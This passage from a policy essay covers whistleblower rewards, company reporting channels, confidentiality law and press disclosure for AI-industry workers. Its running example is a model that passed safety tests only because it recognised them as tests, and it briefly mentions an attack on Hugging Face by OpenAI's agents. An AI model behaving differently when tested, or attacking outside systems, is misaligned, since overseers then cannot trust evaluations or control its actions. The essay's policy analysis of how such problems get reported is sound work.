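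Experiments also show that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, according to a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier that Beri and Baker cite. The review found conflicting evidence on whether money displaces moral motives. In a survey experiment, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt a strong duty to report. Many AI safety researchers may feel such a duty. But money can also help people who want to report for moral reasons and cannot afford to.

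There is also evidence that rewards reduce fraud itself. Jetson Leder-Luis studied whistleblower lawsuits against health care providers that had overcharged Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The suits recovered $1.9 billion, and he estimated that they saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring further overcharging. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to rewards under the SEC programme with companies whose insiders could already claim rewards under state laws. Accounting fraud fell more at the newly exposed companies.

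These studies are better evidence than the total penalties credited to the SEC programme, because the SEC would have discovered some of the wrongdoing anyway. Beri and Baker put that total at more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023.

### Weak claims and internal reporting

Critics worry that the chance of an award attracts poor tips. The SEC received 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, but more than 14,000 came from two people, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblowers' lawyers see a surge in tips driven by AI, although the SEC's own total fell slightly in 2026.

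Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little damage unless they succeed. If regulators often fined innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law because obeying it would no longer protect them. This is right about the incentive to comply, but regulators still have to read the false tips. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50people for the job. Few officials can judge a technical warning about AI, so a large number of poor tips could cause them to miss an urgent one.

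Employers worry that staff will skip the company's own channels and go straight to the regulator for the money. Staff have some legal reason to do so, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the retaliation rules in the 2010 act protect only people who have reported to the SEC. The SEC partly offsets this incentive. It treats someone who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days as having reported to it on the earlier date, and it can increase the award for someone who took part in the company's own process.

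Many people who could earn a reward first raise the problem with their employer. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 whistleblowers who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. Of the 22 who were insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. They named integrity, altruism and justice among their main motives, even though they were entitled to a share of the proceeds. Half of the 26 reported health problems from the stress. Like Beri and Baker's sample, this one leaves out people whose reports failed, so it cannot show how many others went straight to the government without success.

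Because the award is a share of the fine, an insider may gain by waiting to report a violation until it grows. This delay matters more for safety than for finance. A few more months of accounting fraud cost investors money, but someone could steal a badly secured AI model in that time.

### What carries over to AI?

When rewards are a share of fines, the size of the fines limits them. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so a programme with the same threshold would never pay for a single violation. Without a threshold, the largest possible award, at 30% of the fine, would be $300,000, or about half a year's pay for the engineer in the earlier example. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of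 $5 billion, 10% of the maximum fine would be $15 million, but EU law does not offer whistleblowers a share.

Beri and Baker want an AI programme to pay more than 30% unless the fines are very large, because AI workers give up lucrative careers in a small field. They also want the fines to exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. They say the award must stay below the fine so that an employee and a company can't arrange a violation, collect the award and split the profit.

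A reward of 30% of the penalty doesn't help someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law, because there is no penalty to share. SB 53's second level of protection and Grassley's bill are meant to encourage such warnings. A government could pay a fixed sum instead, but it would have to decide which warnings deserved one. Accountants can usually determine whether a company invented its sales, but there is no comparable way to determine whether a model would have escaped its developer's control. If the company acts on the warning and nothing happens, the whistleblower may have prevented a disaster or may have been mistaken about the danger.

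Rewards therefore fit best where an AI company has broken a specific rule and left records of it, such as by hiding test results that the law required it to publish. For warnings about danger, replacing the worker's lost income for a year or two may be more useful. This modest payment would attract fewer opportunists than a share of a fine, and the research on unemployment benefits suggests it could still lead more people to report. An official would only have to decide that the worker had reasonable grounds for the warning, not that the danger was real.

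### Rewards that could reach AI companies

Some AI workers can already earn a reward for reporting a problem if it is also a fraud. The SEC's programme applies if the company deceived investors, and the False Claims Act applies if it deceived the government to win a contract. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up such rewards. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed in April 2025, would reward people who report the smuggling of AI chips, but it concerns export rules, not the safety of models.

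California considered rewarding people who report breaches of its consumer privacy law, which applies to businesses including AI companies. Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced the bill, AB 2021, in February 2026, and the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, sponsored it. CalPrivacy's deputy director, Maureen Mahoney, argued that "anti-retaliation alone does little to motivate whistleblowers to take the first step" (CalPrivacy, 2026). The regulator would have gained from more tips, but the record of Sarbanes-Oxley gives its view some support.

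AB 2021 would have paid whistleblowers between 15% and 33% of the fines that CalPrivacy collected because of their information, and given employees and contractors up to three years to sue over retaliation, according to Mondaq. In 2025 CalPrivacy fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million. If the bill had applied and an insider had prompted that case, the insider would have received between $202,500 and $445,500.

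To discourage weak claims, the bill required anyone seeking an award to have a lawyer and to swear that the information was true to the best of their knowledge. Mondaq's *California Proposes Financial Incentive For Data Privacy Violation Whistleblowers* adds that people could have reported anonymously. The lawyer requirement might also have kept out some good claims, since lawyers paid a share of the award have little reason to take a case with a small fine.

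An AI worker could have used AB 2021 to report that a company had trained a model on personal data it was legally required to delete, but would have received no reward for warning that the same model could help someone build a weapon.

The bill appears to have died. According to Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update & Authorization of CalPrivacy's Positions on Pending Legislation*, it was still waiting for two committees on May 1 and had until May 29 to pass the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) records no action after March 2. By August, Mahoney's *Legislative Update & Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation* no longer listed it among the bills the agency was sponsoring. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill in the session that opens on December 7.

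## How should reports be received, and what may stay confidential?

Protection and rewards may persuade a worker to report a danger, but the report will do little good unless the person who receives it can understand and act on it. That person may also need to see trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker. A good reporting system has to keep such information from the public while still sharing it with people who could deal with the danger.

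### One report inside a company

Suppose that three weeks before a model's planned release, an engineer discovers that it passed its safety tests only because it detected that they were tests. The engineer tells a manager, who does nothing. The engineer then sends an anonymous report to the company's hotline.

Someone must first classify the report. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a report of "misconduct" leads to an investigation. An "AI safety concern" leads to a review of whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The engineer's report could be either, because OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework as a safety concern but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Someone who wants an investigation may therefore have to accuse a colleague of intentionally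 breaking the rules.

The recipient must then protect the engineer's identity. OpenAI's hotline lets the company exchange messages with anonymous reporters, and OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify them. But the content of a report can reveal who wrote it. If only four people saw the test results, anyone who learns what the report is about can narrow the author down to those four. An investigator can make the author harder to identify by requesting the records of several tests at once.

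Technical assessment is harder still, because the people who understand the tests best may have designed them, or may own shares that will rise in value with the launch. A company lawyer is less involved in the project but may not see why a test result matters. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 reports, ten of which describe a serious danger. A generalist who recognises 60% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 30% of the others will flag 63 reports, only six of them serious, and miss four serious ones. An expert who recognises 90% and wrongly flags 10% will flag 28, nine of them serious, and miss one serious report.

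Outside experts can bring knowledge and independence to an investigation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that their investigators could hire such experts without management's approval. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that an ethics board could also receive reports and take them to the company's directors. The board would be part of the company or under contract to it, so sharing secrets with it would be less of a problem. But staff would have to trust the board, and at least one member would need relevant experience.

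A correct safety assessment has no effect if the executives who want to launch the model can ignore it. OpenAI may pass a safety concern to its Safety Advisory Group or to a committee of its board. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the advisory group. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

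The engineer also needs an answer in time to decide whether to take the concern elsewhere. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the person when the review is over. In this example even 30 days would be too long, because the model would already be on sale. The answer should include reasons, so the engineer can correct a misunderstanding or recognise their own mistake.

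If the company rejects the report, the engineer will probably have nowhere to appeal. The Future of Life Institute gave Google five points out of ten for its appeal process and gave every other company zero. No company earned points for monitoring for retaliation for a year after a case closes. OpenAI may check for retaliation after 30 to 45 days in some misconduct cases, but a manager could retaliate later, at the next pay review.

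### What five companies promise

The table summarises the companies' policies and their answers to the institute's surveys. The institute gave the scores, which are out of ten, for late 2025 and July 2026.

| Company | What staff may report | Anonymity | Who handles safety reports | Reports outside the company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | Misconduct, and safety concerns even if no rule is broken | Hotline with two-way messages | Compliance team, with subject experts | Any public authority; the press only where EU law allows | 4.8 → 5.4 |
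| Anthropic | Breaches of its safety framework; an unpublished policy covers other misconduct | Outside reporting service | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Public authorities; no credit for protecting disclosures to the press | 4.7 → 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Misconduct and safety concerns, under unpublished policies | Hotline or similar | Not public | Public authorities, and the press in some cases | 4.9 → 5.6 |
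| Meta | Misconduct; rules for AI dangers still in development | Planned for AI dangers | Governance staff, Chief AI Officer, and Director of Alignment and Risk (planned) | Public authorities; no credit for protecting disclosures to the press | 2.2 → 4.7 |
| xAI | Breaches of law | Allowed, with no stated technical safeguards | Compliance or legal department | Regulators only | 1.0 → 1.0 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that cover AI safety reports, and Anthropic's covers just one kind. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the information about the other three companies on trust. The Future of Life Institute's scores also depend on how much a company reveals, because the institute gives zero points where it has no information. Meta scored 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute (2025) assessment, and its later rise may be partly because it answered the 2026 survey.

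The ranking of the top three companies means little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way messages, even though OpenAI's policy clearly offers them. Full marks for that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, the same as Google's.

Reporting channels at several companies are not independent enough. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, who is also the company's chief science officer. Kaplan can probably judge a technical report quickly, but he may have helped make the decision that the report criticises. Meta plans to send reports to its Chief AI Officer, who has a similar conflict.

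OpenAI's compliance team now coordinates reports. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes this as an improvement on the legal team's heavy involvement, but AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team is of executives. It also found that only the policy's appendix for the European Union includes a promise to get a reporter's consent before sharing identifying information. AIWI had discussed an earlier version of the policy with OpenAI, and counted eight of its own 13 recommendations as at least partly met.

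A policy also does not guarantee protection. AIWI warns that workers usually cannot enforce such promises in court. Meta's score more than doubled while the company was enforcing its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

The best evidence would be figures on how many people report, how many stay anonymous, how the company responds and how many suffer retaliation. None of the companies earned any points for measuring these. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish yearly statistics on their reporting systems, so confidentiality is a weak reason to publish nothing. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its policy works, but AIWI was still waiting to see whether it would publish the results.

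### Recipients outside the company

AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. This makes internal reporting look more dangerous than it is, because about 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had also reported internally first, and an employer is unlikely to punish someone for a confidential report it does not know about. Still, the engineer has reason to consult a lawyer before using the hotline.

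In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, without naming any company. Workers may report anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). A law firm's briefing on Mondaq lists laws her office could use, including a state data security law, a federal anti-hacking law and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act. The firm also advises AI companies to check that staff have a useful way to raise concerns internally. The portal may therefore improve companies' own reporting systems even if few people use it.

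James's office can sue a company that breaks these laws, but it is unclear who in the office would assess a claim that a model had recognised it was being tested. The office may also be unable to act on a danger that breaks no law.

The European Union's AI Office has more specialised knowledge. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI provider send documents in any EU language and answer questions anonymously. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists contractors and shareholders among the eligible users. Three staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI advised on the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them.

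The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report the results within three months, or six in some cases. These deadlines are reasonable for an investigation but too slow to stop a release three weeks away, unless staff treat the report as urgent. Workers should also choose the right form, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts reports of the same kinds of violation but requires a name and contact details.

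Nonprofit groups can help before a worker makes any report. AIWI connects insiders with lawyers who work for free and helps them find grants for their defence. Through its Third Opinion service, a worker can ask independent experts a question anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether test results could be worthless if a model recognises the tests, without naming the model. The experts can help the worker find out whether a worry is reasonable, but they never see the company's tests, so they cannot settle whether those tests failed.

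Neither the New York attorney general nor the AI Office appears to have published how many reports it has received from AI workers, so there is no way to tell how often workers use these channels.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a competitor could learn it for free from a newspaper. Secrecy can also protect the public. A report that a model helps people make a dangerous virus may include the instructions the model gave, and one that a safeguard fails may include the prompts that defeat it. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and publishing them before anyone could fix them would have helped criminals more than users.

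The most persuasive argument against leaks is that they damage trust within research teams. Researchers need to write down doubts before they know whether the doubts are justified. If they expect any memo to reach a journalist, they may stop writing memos or leave worried colleagues out of meetings. The company would then find fewer problems, and investigators would have fewer records to examine later. Leaks can also hurt the cause they seem to support. The safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said that a leak they deny making had set back their work.

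These are strong reasons to control who sees sensitive details, but they do not justify stopping a worker from telling an official that a danger exists. A worker can usually give the warning without revealing those details. For example, the worker can report that a safeguard failed in 30% of tests, while the prompts that defeated it can stay in a secure room until an expert needs them.

### What may workers disclose?

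The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows this kind of limited disclosure in the United States. People who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, are immune from liability under trade secret law if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing that is closed to the public. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of a worker's confidentiality agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the act.

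The immunity has several gaps:

- It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to independent testers such as METR.
- It covers only American officials, so a Californian who sends trade secrets to the EU's AI Office could not rely on it.
- It requires a suspected violation of law, so it might not cover a trade secret in a warning that SB 53 protects even though the danger breaks no law.
- It does not excuse unlawful access to files.

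Workers may also have to prove that they qualify for immunity. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus claimed immunity, but a federal judge let the case continue because Loftus had not yet shown what he meant to do with the documents. The engineer would be safer describing where the test records are than copying them all.

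The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids agreements that impede reports to the commission about possible securities law violations, and it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. It had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had silenced, but treated the wording itself as a violation. In 2024, whistleblowers made a similar allegation to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements.

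The engineer could use this rule if the company had told investors that the model passed its tests. The rule would not help if the engineer warned another agency about a danger unrelated to investors.

Reporting on classified work is much more restricted. A worker who gives classified information to a journalist may commit a crime even if it reveals wrongdoing, and a lawyer may need a security clearance to hear the details. Reports usually go to the inspector general of the agency concerned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists separate whistleblower laws for military and intelligence staff. Under the law for intelligence staff, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent concern seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. This route keeps the information secret, but an inspector general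 may know little about AI.

### A specialised whistleblower office

One government office could combine the expertise, clearances and legal powers that are now spread among several. Beri and Baker based their recommendations for such an office on their study of 30 whistleblowers. They conclude that a programme will work better if it allows anonymous reporting, has enough staff and money, and advises people who are still deciding whether to report. Potential whistleblowers need such advice. One employee of a leading AI company told AIWI that a dedicated channel would be valuable if staff could "feel certain that sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate".

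The office would need engineers who can check technical claims and who have security clearances, since AI companies do classified work. It would also need the power to demand records, so that workers could tell officials which ones to request and fewer secrets would leave the company. Otherwise, the office could check a claim only against the documents the worker brought, which would encourage workers to take more of them.

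An idea from arms control could help protect workers' identities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that companies regularly send relevant employees to a secure office run by inspectors. If 300 employees each visited twice a year, a manager could not infer from a visit that an employee had reported something. The visits would take time, and a company might leave relevant employees off its list, so the inspectors would have to check the list against publications and other public information.

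A specialised office faces three main objections. The first is that it would struggle to hire, because AI companies pay engineers far more than governments do. Staff on loan from the companies would be cheaper, but they might have to judge former colleagues or future employers. The second is that an office full of AI companies' secrets would be an obvious target for spies, which is a good reason to examine sensitive material on the company's premises and keep few copies. The third is that the office may receive very few reports. A small team inside an existing agency would cost less and could grow if it received more reports than it could handle.

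The office would also need a way to act on warnings about dangers when no law has been broken. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes a House bill from July 2026 that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. If the bill became law, the office could pass a warning to the auditors, who could look for the problem without revealing that anyone had reported it.

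### When is it right to go to the press?

Some public warnings reveal no secrets. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and warned that people could lose control of AI. He appears to have given his opinion without releasing company documents. The usual reasons for confidentiality do not apply to such a warning, and a company that uses a non-disparagement agreement to prevent one is protecting its reputation.

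Within days of Coxon's warning, dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. One policy adviser said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Coxon's warning was not the only cause, because the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had already alarmed many politicians. The attention did not quickly produce a law, and Grassley tried and failed to pass his whistleblower bill later that month.

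Giving a journalist confidential documents is much harder to justify. Nobody can take a secret back after publication, and a journalist may be no better than a government lawyer at judging whether a test result is alarming. The worker may also be wrong. But the official channels sometimes fail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a recurring pattern in which technology companies lose interest in their safety teams and cut the teams' funding, and some of the staff then turn to reporters or sign open letters. Platformer's author is one of those reporters, so he naturally hears from people for whom internal channels have failed.

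The EU Whistleblower Directive has a sensible test for protecting public disclosures. It can protect them if officials delay, if danger is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. OpenAI repeats these conditions in its policy for European staff. Elsewhere, the policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. An OpenAI employee in Dublin could therefore be protected for a disclosure that might get a colleague in San Francisco fired.

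By this test, the engineer should normally go to an authority first, even with only three weeks left. Going to the press would be easier to justify if the authority had no power to act or would not look at the report before the release, and if the model could cause serious harm soon afterwards. The engineer should also have strong evidence and reveal only what people need to know to protect themselves or demand action. Here, it would be enough to say that the model had recognised its safety tests and that the company planned to release it anyway, without publishing the tests, the model's design or the names of colleagues.
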